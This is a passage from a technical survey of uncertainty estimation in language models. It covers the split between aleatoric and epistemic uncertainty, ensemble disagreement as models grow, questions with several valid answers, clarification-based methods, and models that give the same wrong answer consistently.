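Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the split but reject its usual interpretation. One of their objections uses a case like a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Each possibility has zero entropy, so the full 1 bit of total entropy is mutual information. The person knows more about this coin than about the untested one, because she has ruled out every bias in between. Yet mutual information is at its maximum for the trick coin and only 0.28 bits for the untested one. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

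One reply is that a single toss of the trick coin would remove all uncertainty about the next. For the untested coin, one toss would lower the entropy of the next by 0.08 bits on average, and unlimited tosses would lower it by only 0.28 bits. Mutual information therefore gives the right amount for both coins if epistemic uncertainty means the uncertainty that learning could remove, but it ranks them in the wrong order if the term means how little someone knows about the coin.

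Researchers use both definitions, so calling a number "epistemic" doesn't specify what it measures. In 2025 Michael Kirchhof and others argued that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects one common definition in its title.

Another objection is that mutual information depends on where the plausible probabilities lie, not only on how widely they range. Wimmer and colleagues argue that ranges of the same width represent the same knowledge and should score equally. If every chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, the mutual information is 0.039 bits. It rises to 0.043 for the range from 0.45 to 0.85, and to 0.068 for the range from 0.6 to 1. (Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 for the second range, but the integral gives 0.043.) This objection seems less damaging than the trick coin,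 because a given error in a probability matters more near certainty. Predicting 0.9 when the true chance is 1 adds 0.15 bits of surprise on average, while predicting 0.5 when it is 0.6 adds 0.03.

A more serious problem is that the aleatoric term only estimates the true randomness and can be far from it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), by Freddie Bickford Smith, Tom Rainforth and others, examines what such terms estimate. For the untested coin, the average entropy of 0.72 bits estimates how random its tosses are. The actual coin may be almost fair, with an entropy near 1 bit, or so biased that its entropy is near zero. Wimmer and colleagues stress that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. The estimate also changes as the person learns, although the coin stays the same. For the capital of Australia, the true entropy is zero, so everything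 in the table's "average entropy" column comes from ignorance but is counted as chance.

If the workshop makes every bias equally often, 0.72 bits is the correct average entropy over all its coins, so the estimate is right in the long run. For language models, we have no such known frequencies. An ensemble contains whatever models the training method produced, and nothing guarantees that their average entropy is right even in the long run.

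Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. They think a learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. For a coin, if both maximums are 1 bit, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, even if the coin is fair. They suggest that the total minus the epistemic part may be only a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that learning can remove would reject the premise that it starts at 1 bit, since learning a coin's bias does not normally make its tosses predictable.

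Wimmer and colleagues tested the aleatoric and epistemic estimates on image classifiers, using ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which needs less compute because it samples alternative weights around those of one trained network. In three of the four tests, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the data. It should not have fallen, because more training data does not make the images less noisy. When they reduced the images to a tenth of their resolution, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimate stayed very low in most tests.

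They also took classifiers trained on rectangles and tested them on a kind of shape the classifiers had never seen. With the Laplace method, almost all of the extra uncertainty appeared in the epistemic term, while with the ensemble, the epistemic and aleatoric terms both rose. The Laplace method's total uncertainty was also about five times the ensemble's. The same formulas gave different results because the two methods generated different sets of alternative models.

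### Entropy and loss in a calibrated model

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, define epistemic uncertainty without using an ensemble. They start from a model's loss, which is its average surprise at the next token over many texts. By the cross-entropy identity, the loss is the average entropy of the true distribution (the irreducible loss) plus the average KL divergence between that distribution and the model's prediction (the reducible loss). For a fully calibrated model, the loss also equals the model's average entropy. Full calibration means that if we collect all the texts for which the model predicts the same distribution q, the tokens that come next follow q. The average surprise for those texts is then H(q). Averaging over all the predictions that the model makes gives

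average entropy = irreducible loss + reducible loss.

In this case, the reducible loss equals the mutual information between the next token and the text so far, given the model's prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues count this as epistemic because it is information in the text that the model did not use.

Their example of a calibrated but ignorant model ignores the text and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. It is fully calibrated because tokens do occur at those rates. A simpler case is a set of 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". A model that always gives each answer a probability of 0.5 is calibrated and has an average entropy of 1 bit. All of this entropy is epistemic, since a model that knew the answers would have an entropy of zero. The same predictions about 100 coin tosses would also have an average entropy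 of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. An ensemble of identical models of this kind would have no mutual information, so the ensemble split would count the whole bit as aleatoric in both cases.

The identity for calibrated models classifies the model's ignorance correctly, but using it requires the irreducible loss, which nobody can calculate from the model's predictions. The identity also applies only to averages, so we can't use it to find how much of the entropy on a particular question is epistemic.

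A real model may also not be fully calibrated, in which case its reducible loss includes the loss from miscalibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by fitting corrections that used only a model's predictions, then measuring how much they reduced the loss on new text. Across 45 public models, the reduction was less than 0.34% of the original loss. For the small character-level models they trained, it was below 1% of the estimated reducible loss. These results support the assumption of calibration but don't prove it, since a better correction might reduce the loss further. The public models were also base models, without the later training on human ratings that can shift probabilities for other reasons.

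### Visible and shared error

To work out how much of the reducible loss an ensemble can reveal, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare the average loss of its members with the loss of their pooled prediction. They call the difference the spread. The spread is the error that pooling removes, so it is visible as disagreement. The pooled prediction's own reducible loss is invisible to the ensemble and includes the errors that all the members share:

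average reducible loss of a member = spread + reducible loss of the pool.

They mostly use geometric pooling, which averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescales the result to add up to 1. If two models give Canberra, the right answer, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their pooled probability is 0.5. The models' losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, an average of 1.74, and the pool's loss is 1 bit. The spread is the difference, 0.74 bits, and it doesn't capture the remaining 1 bit of error. If both models give Canberra 0.01, their average loss and the pool's loss are both 6.64 bits, so the spread is zero and captures none of the error.

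The geometric spread is defined by losses, but it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. For two members it is −log₂ Σ √(q₁q₂), which here is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. The mutual information for the same pair is 0.53 bits. The two measures are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close, but only the spread matches the reduction in loss exactly.

Ensemble members can share an error because they learned from the same text or because their architecture cannot represent the right answer. Training one architecture repeatedly can reveal what *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) calls approximation uncertainty, but it reveals little about whether that architecture is the right one.

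### Disagreement and model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in 72 comparisons of public language models. Some ensembles consisted of repeated training runs with different random seeds, and others of models with slightly different training recipes. A third group combined models that differed more, such as similar-sized models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest models had 671 billion parameters each. They also trained their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time, in 35 combinations of model size and amount of training data. They tested the ensembles on web text collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training.

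In each family, the spread shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. The shared error shrank in proportion to N^(−α). A larger exponent means a faster decrease:

| Models | γ (spread) | α (shared error) | Fall in spread with ten times the parameters | Fall in shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 43% |
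| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

Each exponent comes from a few model sizes and can be sensitive to which sizes are included. Including two smaller Pythia models lowers that family's γ from 0.200 to 0.138. The spread also shrank more slowly on tokens that were hard for another model to predict, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that these tokens explain why the spread declines slowly overall.

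In every family, the shared error falls faster than the disagreement as models grow, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty. In the Pythia ensembles, this share rose from about 8% at 14 million parameters to 12% at 405 million, and in the Delphi ensembles, from 9% at 447 million to 14% at 9.7 billion. If the same trends continued to a trillion parameters, the estimated share would range from 13% to 33% across families, so most of the epistemic uncertainty would still not appear as disagreement.

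All these percentages, though not the measured spread itself, depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss, the floor that no model can go below. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose the floor that best fitted the observed losses, 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any tested model achieved. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so the spread makes up a larger share of it. If the true floor were below 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, the visible share would fall with size instead of rising. Those values lie outside the plausible range, but that range comes from a fit that assumes the spread and the shared error each follow a power law. A single power law for their sum fits the losses about as well, but it would eventually make the visible share exceed 100%, which is impossible.

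### Comparing spread with entropy

To know which predictions to distrust, a user needs a score for each one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared two such scores, spread and the entropy of a single model, by how well they predict the reducible loss in each context. They estimated this loss by treating a stronger language model's distribution as the truth and calculating the KL divergence from it to the ensemble's members. They then fitted a straight line to predict this divergence from each score, and tested the lines on 1,280 new contexts for each public family.

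The table gives the results for the largest models tested in each family. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Models | Reference model | R² of spread | R² of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | MPT-30B | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | OLMo-7B | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | Delphi 25B | 0.35 | 0.12 |

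Spread did better than entropy in all four families, and a linear probe of the model's internal activity did worse than both. For the small character-level models, however, entropy was more accurate than spread at every size.

The choice of reference may favour spread in some of these tests. A reference from the same family as the ensemble is likely to share some of its errors, and the tests don't count shared errors. In the Qwen test, the reference belongs to the same generation as the older model in each pair, so any consistent difference between the generations will increase both the disagreement within the pair and the newer model's distance from the reference. Pythia is the only public family whose reference comes from an unrelated developer, and it shows the smallest advantage for spread.

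These scores concern the next token in ordinary text, and the experiment did not test whether spread picks out false answers to questions.

### Ensembles that share training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to obtain an ensemble. One is late branching, in which a single model trains for a while and then splits into copies that continue on the same remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the spread between independently trained models this loses. Their character-level models followed an approximate law,

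lost share ≈ 0.857 × (b / T)^0.445,

where b / T is the fraction of training that the copies have in common. If two copies separate halfway through, the formula predicts a loss of about 63% of the spread. Sharing that half saves only a quarter of the cost of training two models. If they separate with a tenth of the training left, the predicted loss is 82%.

A LoRA ensemble is another common way to reduce the resources needed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a trained model's weights and trains small additional matrices, so the members differ only in these matrices. Among pairs that separated at the same late point, LoRA pairs had between a quarter and half the spread of pairs that updated all their weights. They had 9% to 18% of the spread of independently trained pairs. LoRA and full-weight training also used different optimisers and learning rates, so the small number of trainable weights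 may not be the only cause. Each setting had only one original model and one pair.

Low disagreement in such an ensemble is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because the members inherited most of their knowledge, and most of their mistakes, from the same original model. Training the members to disagree more does not solve the problem. In another experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a copy during training for differing from its parent. This made the disagreement 2.3 to 2.7 times larger, but it also worsened the members' predictions, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain from pooling. Most of the extra disagreement came from errors that the reward had introduced.

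### The collapse of disagreement in large models

Disagreement also falls with model size in ensembles whose members are trained independently. Some of this decline is desirable, since larger models have learned more and have less to disagree about. In 2024, Andreas Kirsch described a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models and linked it to the idea that a large model may act as an implicit ensemble.

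An example shows how that could reduce disagreement even if the large models have learned nothing more about the answer. Suppose each small model, when asked about Australia's capital, is equally likely to give Canberra a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Across many models, the average prediction is 0.5, and its entropy of 1 bit splits into 0.47 bits of average entropy and 0.53 bits of mutual information. Now suppose each large model behaves like the average of ten small ones chosen at random. Most large models then give Canberra a probability fairly close to 0.5. The average prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information falls to about 0.05 bits. The other 0.95 bits now count as aleatoric, although the question has one right answer and the large models give it no more probability on average than the small ones do.

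Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same decline in disagreement as Kirsch, but also accounted for shared error, which declines faster. Their results give no reason to treat low disagreement as low ignorance, since the visible share never exceeded about 15% in the public seed ensembles they measured. In the example, a user who had learned from the small models to distrust any answer with more than 0.2 bits of mutual information would accept every answer from the large ones.

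## Questions with more than one right answer

When a question has several correct answers, an accurate model may spread its probability over them. For example, Sydney and Melbourne are both correct answers to "Name one of Australia's two largest cities". Suppose the true distribution p gives each city a probability of 0.5. A model that does the same has an entropy of 1 bit but a KL divergence of zero, so it has no epistemic uncertainty about the question. A model that splits its probability evenly between Canberra and Sydney when asked for Australia's capital also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its KL divergence is 1 bit because only Canberra is correct.

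| Question | Model's probabilities | Entropy H(q) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two largest cities | Sydney 0.5, Melbourne 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The capital | Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One of the two largest cities | Sydney 0.99, Melbourne 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 2.33 bits |

In the last row, the entropy is low but the KL divergence is high. The model's distribution is far from the true one, but every answer it gives is correct, so it is debatable whether the model is ignorant.

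### Why entropy works when there is one answer

Researchers have mostly tested uncertainty scores on datasets such as TriviaQA, whose questions are meant to have a single answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why entropy does well on such questions. They define epistemic uncertainty as KL(p||q). If only one answer is right, this equals −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer.

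When a question has only one right answer, high entropy guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. If there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.72 bits, neither answer has a probability above 0.8. That includes the right answer, so the KL divergence is at least −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. This minimum rises with entropy.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because the model may be nearly certain of a wrong answer. But these errors add so much to the average loss that a model with a low average loss cannot make many of them. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.08 bits or less means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.99. If that answer is wrong, the surprise at the right one is at least 6.64 bits. Suppose 80% of a model's predictions are this confident, a share w of those are wrong, and the average loss over all questions is 0.3 bits. The confident errors alone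 contribute at least 0.8 × w × 6.64 bits to the average, so

w ≤ 0.3 / (0.8 × 6.64) = 0.056.

At most 5.6% of the confident predictions can be wrong. With an average loss of 2 bits, the limit would be 38%, so the result is of little use for a weak model. It is also of little use for a narrow subject on which a generally good model does badly, because the loss is averaged over all the questions.

Similar reasoning applies to ensembles. The mutual information of an ensemble cannot exceed the entropy of its average prediction, so high mutual information implies high entropy and therefore a high KL divergence. If the members are accurate, each has low entropy, so the mutual information is close to the entropy of the average prediction.

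### Why the guarantee fails with several answers

These results require p to put all its probability on one answer. If several answers are valid, p can be any distribution. For a given q, the KL divergence is then zero if p equals q. If p instead puts all its probability on the answer that q makes least probable, the divergence is at least log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible answers. Tomov and colleagues conclude that no formula based on q alone can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

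Comparing several models does not solve the problem. The "fire triangle" is the three things a fire needs: heat, fuel and oxygen. If three models are asked to name one of them and each is certain of a different one, their mutual information is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the highest possible value for three models. Yet if the three answers are equally valid, the models' average prediction, which gives each answer a probability of one third, is exactly right.

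The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. The difficulty comes from not knowing how many answers are valid, rather than from the number itself. Tomov and colleagues point out that if we knew a question had K equally good answers, we could calculate the KL divergence from q. Low entropy would then be the warning sign.

### Tests with estimated answer distributions

To measure how well the scores work in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p. They started from two existing datasets. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduced the first, a set of 2,042 clearly worded questions with several answers each. The second, AmbigQA (2020), contains questions that people can read in more than one way.

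A language model rewrote each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" The researchers searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers. Another model checked whether each passage stated the fact. The share of passages for each answer became its probability in p. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, the search found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

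Tomov and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. They sampled 30 answers per question to estimate q. For each score, they calculated the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also had the higher KL divergence. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. The ranges below cover all six models, except for the ensembles, which combined three models each.

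| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| One minus the probability of the best answer string | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Two-layer probe of internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On MAQA\*, semantic entropy and mutual information were barely better than guessing. They were somewhat more useful on AmbigQA\*, where the reference distributions have lower average entropy (0.64 nats, compared with 1.11). For the most ambiguous questions, higher scores tended to go with *lower* KL divergence.

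The problem was worse with larger models. On MAQA\*, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters but only 0.52 for one with 27 billion. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often do not know any valid answer, so their guesses vary widely and their high entropy comes from ignorance. A larger model knows more of the valid answers, so more of its entropy reflects the variety among them.

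### How far can the reference distributions be trusted?

Tomov and colleagues repeated the search on two much larger text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and obtained similar distributions for most questions. The scores on MAQA\* stayed close to chance with all three collections. Allowing for random error in the counts lowered the scores slightly further.

But agreement between text collections does not show that text frequency is the right target. Tomov and colleagues use the example of medication for type 2 diabetes. Writers may mention metformin more often than other drugs, but how often they mention it is not the probability that it suits a patient. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited training data. They dropped every question that had an answer the search never found, so the datasets leave out the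 rarest facts.

The KL divergence also depends on the arbitrary probability of 0.01 that the researchers assigned to any valid answer missing from a model's 30 samples. If a model always gives the same one of two equally valid answers, the divergence is about 2.3 bits, but it would be about 4 bits with a probability of 0.001. This choice matters most for instruction-tuned models, which gave a single answer on most questions, even those with several valid ones.

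A larger problem is that a model can have a high KL divergence without giving wrong answers. For example, a model asked for one of Australia's two largest cities might name Sydney or Melbourne with probability 0.25 each and Perth with probability 0.5. It would be wrong half the time, and its KL divergence would be 1 bit. A model that names Sydney with probability 0.99 and Melbourne with probability 0.01 would never be wrong, but its divergence would be 2.33 bits. The near-chance results therefore show that entropy fails to predict how far a model is from text frequencies. A separate test is needed to determine whether it also fails to predict errors.

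### Predicting errors when answers vary

Yang and colleagues ran such a test on their original questions and asked models to list all the answers. They measured token entropy at the start of each answer and counted an answer as wrong if it was not on the list of valid ones. For questions about world knowledge, the AUROC of entropy was 0.64 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.72 on questions with one answer. For a Mistral model, it was 0.69 on both kinds of question. They conclude that entropy and the consistency of repeated answers remain useful when there are several valid answers, though the benefit depends on the task.

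In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separated three causes of uncertainty by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. The first version has a single answer, so any uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. The second asks for any one of several valid answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?" People checked all the versions.

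They compared 16 uncertainty scores on four open models and GPT-4.1, using a measure called the prediction rejection ratio. It shows how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as a system withholds its most uncertain ones. The ratio is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one. An answer to an unclear question counted as wrong unless the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The table gives averages over the five models:

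| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Model's stated probability | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every average fell but remained well above zero, so entropy still helped to find errors. Much of the fall on questions with several valid answers came from the two largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The published figures imply that their average ratio for semantic entropy fell from about 0.60 to 0.25, while the average for the three smaller models fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. The larger models made few mistakes (GPT-4.1 answered 92% of these questions correctly), so their individual results are less precise. Still, the pattern agrees with Tomov and colleagues' finding that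 entropy becomes less informative as models learn more valid answers.

When a question had several valid answers, correct responses got higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped more with the scores of wrong responses. When a question was unclear, the models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. They usually settled on one reading and answered as if the question were clear. Goloburda and colleagues found that uncertainty was therefore lower on these questions than on clear questions that the models got wrong.

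The question "When did *The Office* end?" has more than one right answer because there is a British series and an American one with that name. If a model always gives the correct end date of the American series, its entropy is zero, even though the question doesn't specify which series the user meant. If it chose between the two series with equal probability and always gave the correct date for the one it chose, its entropy would be 1 bit.

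The three causes call for different responses. A model that lacks the knowledge should look the answer up, and one that has learned several valid answers can give any of them. If the question is unclear, the model should ask what the user means. Several methods are meant to identify which case applies.

### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

Iterative prompting, which Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and others proposed in 2024, tests whether showing a model an earlier answer changes the probabilities of its next answers. The program samples an answer, adds it to the prompt as a possible answer, and repeats the question. The probabilities should stay roughly the same if the model has learned several valid answers, but a model that hasn't learned the answer is more likely to repeat the suggested one.

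The score is the mutual information between the first and second answers. Suppose a model first names each of two cities with probability 0.5. If its probabilities stay at 0.5 whichever city appears in the prompt, the mutual information is zero. If it repeats the city in the prompt 90% of the time, the four possible pairs have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Repeated answers drawn from the true distribution would be independent of each other, so any dependence in the model's answers must be an error. The mutual information is therefore a lower bound on the total error.

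The weak point is the assumption that suggested answers won't change a model's output if it has the relevant knowledge. A model may repeat a suggested answer because it treats the prompt as evidence, or avoid it because it interprets the second request as asking for a different answer. Either behavior raises the mutual information. The mutual information is zero for a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

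In Tomov and colleagues' tests, iterative prompting did about as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA but scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\*, which contains the kind of question the method was designed for. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) also found iterative prompting weak. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on AmbigQA, its prediction rejection ratio was 0.014, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy.

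### Clarifying the question first

In 2024 Bairu Hou and others proposed a method that varies the question instead of the model. One language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each version several times. The total entropy of the answers then splits as it does for an ensemble:

H(Y | x) = average of H(Y | x, C) + I(Y; C | x),

where Y is the answer and C is the clarification. However, the two terms swap roles. The mutual information now measures disagreement between readings of the question, not between models, so it counts as aleatoric. The average entropy that remains once the question is clear counts as epistemic.

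*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" The questioner could mean a team or a player. If a model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the first reading and "Yogi Berra" to the second, its answers to each clarified question have zero entropy. If the two readings are equally likely, its answers to the original question have 1 bit of entropy, all of it from the ambiguity.

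This split fails for clear questions with several valid answers. "Name one of Australia's two largest cities" needs no clarification, so if a model is equally likely to answer Sydney or Melbourne, its 1 bit of entropy all counts as epistemic, even if the model knows both cities.

Walha and colleagues' own method, spectral uncertainty, follows the same procedure but replaces Shannon entropy with von Neumann entropy, so that answers with similar embeddings add less uncertainty. The total uncertainty is the entropy of all the answers together. The epistemic part is the entropy of the answers to each clarification, averaged over the clarifications, and the rest is aleatoric. In the baseball example, the epistemic part is zero, and the aleatoric part is 1 bit if the two answers are completely dissimilar and less if they are partly similar.

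Walha and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric part could identify ambiguous questions and instructions. The table gives the AUROC for two models, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick:

| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | Instructions, Phi-4 | Instructions, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarification with Shannon entropy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
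| Spectral uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. The spectral method did much better on the synthetic instructions than on real questions. Its total uncertainty also predicted wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Phi-4 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.85 for semantic entropy. The comparison is uneven because semantic entropy used ten sampled answers per question, while the spectral method used ten for each of up to ten clarifications. Walha and colleagues did not test the epistemic part on its own, although it is meant to measure what the model does not know.

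A model that lacks the relevant facts can also distort the estimate of ambiguity. It may give the same year for both versions of *The Office*, so the calculation misses the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which adds false ambiguity to the estimate. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity was up to 4.2 percentage points lower with smaller models than with larger ones from the same family.

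Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. Their program groups clarifications that express the same reading and calculates the entropy over readings. If five clarifications of the question about *The Office* specify the American series and five the British one, the entropy is 1 bit. In one version, a model also estimates how likely each reading is. That version had an average AUROC of 0.633 across three datasets, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. The gain in AUROC was largest on database requests, while on AmbigQA the two approaches were about equal. Leaving out the answers also meant generating only a fraction of the text.

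An AUROC of 0.633 is still low, and a program cannot count an interpretation that no clarification mentions. Nahum and colleagues also see it as an advantage that their ambiguity estimate correlates less with measured epistemic uncertainty, because they think the two should be independent. In a real set of questions they may not be, since vague questions might often concern obscure subjects. Their method does not estimate what the model knows, and they exclude clear questions with several answers.

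Even an imperfect estimate of ambiguity can help predict errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then combined their predictions according to how likely a question was to be ambiguous. For the Qwen model on AmbigQA, this raised semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513. Using the dataset's own ambiguity labels instead raised it only to 0.471. The program that estimated ambiguity drew on other uncertainty scores, so part of its benefit may have come from information about errors rather than ambiguity. When the predictors already had all six uncertainty scores, the gain was much smaller, from 0.555 to 0.571.

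### Learning from several answers to each question

Training data usually contain one answer per question. If a model is trained on many similar questions and half the answers are of one kind, it can't distinguish questions with two valid answers from questions with one answer that it has failed to predict. In 2024 Daniel Johnson and others proposed training models on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first in view. Seeing the first answer helps if the model hasn't learned the true distribution of answers, but not if it has.

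Suppose two experts answer each question. They will agree on the capital of Australia, so a model that gives Canberra and Sydney equal probability should assign 0.5 to both experts saying Canberra and 0.5 to both saying Sydney. If the experts are instead asked to name one of the country's two largest cities, each of the four possible pairs of answers has probability 0.25. The entropy of a single answer is 1 bit for both questions, but the mutual information between the two answers is 1 bit for the capital and zero for the largest cities. Similarly, the mutual information between two coin tosses is positive if the coin's bias is unknown and zero if the coin is known to be fair.

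Johnson and others measure the effect with the quantity

P(a, a) − P(a)²,

where P(a, a) is the predicted probability that both experts give answer a. If the predictions for pairs are calibrated, this equals the average squared gap between the model's probability for a and the true one. For Canberra it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is right because the true probability is 1 and the model's is 0.5. For Sydney as one of the two largest cities it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Iterative prompting looks for the same kind of dependence, but in models that nobody has trained to predict pairs.

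Gustaf Ahdritz and others generalised the idea in 2024 as higher-order calibration. Their predictor assigns probabilities to whole answer distributions. For example, it might predict that a question has a 50% chance of having one right answer and a 50% chance of having two equally good ones. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among questions that receive the same prediction, the true distributions occur in the predicted proportions. The average entropy of the predicted distributions then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty of that group of questions.

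Checking this requires several independent answers to each question, and two may not be enough. Suppose that two answers agree on 75% of questions with two candidate answers each. Half the questions could have a single right answer and the other half two equally good ones, which gives an average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.5 bits. Or every question could have an 85/15 split, with the model unable to tell which answer is more common, which gives 0.6 bits. Three answers per question would not distinguish these cases. With four answers per question, all four would agree on 56% of the questions in the first case and 53% in the second.

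The guarantee applies to the average over a group of questions, so it cannot show which of them have several valid answers. Collecting the data is difficult because ordinary text rarely contains several independent answers to the same prompt. Johnson and others worked with images, artificial text and a navigation task, and Ahdritz and others worked with image classification; neither group used large general-purpose language models. The answers must also come from people who know the subject. If both answers in a pair wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model learns that Sydney is the only answer.

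## Wrong answers given consistently

A model that has learned from its training data that Sydney is the capital of Australia may give that answer in all ten samples. The samples then form a single group with a share of 1, and semantic entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Ten samples of the correct answer, "Canberra", would give the same result. The number of meanings and the von Neumann entropy are also at their minimum in both cases, because they depend only on how much the answers differ from one another.

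Ten samples can miss a less probable answer, and drawing more will often reveal it. But if the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.999, there is still about a 90% chance that all of 100 samples will be Sydney.

### Arbitrary guesses and learned errors

Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised them can only guess. In 2023 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued that a calibrated model must invent such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and others extended the argument in 2025 and added that most tests encourage guessing, because they give no credit for "I don't know". A model with no information about a birthday should spread its probability over about 365 dates. Its entropy would be 8.5 bits, and ten samples would almost never agree, so high entropy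 would be a clear sign that the model is guessing.

When a misconception is common in the training text, the model learns to give the wrong answer a high probability. Faulty reasoning can also produce the same error every time. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 20% off the reduced price. The total discount is 36%, but a model that adds the percentages will answer 40% on every run.

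A language model can make the same guess at an arbitrary fact every time it is sampled. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of questions about obscure people, such as "What is X's occupation?", to which models sometimes gave a common answer, such as "politician", with confidence in every sample.

### How common are consistent errors?

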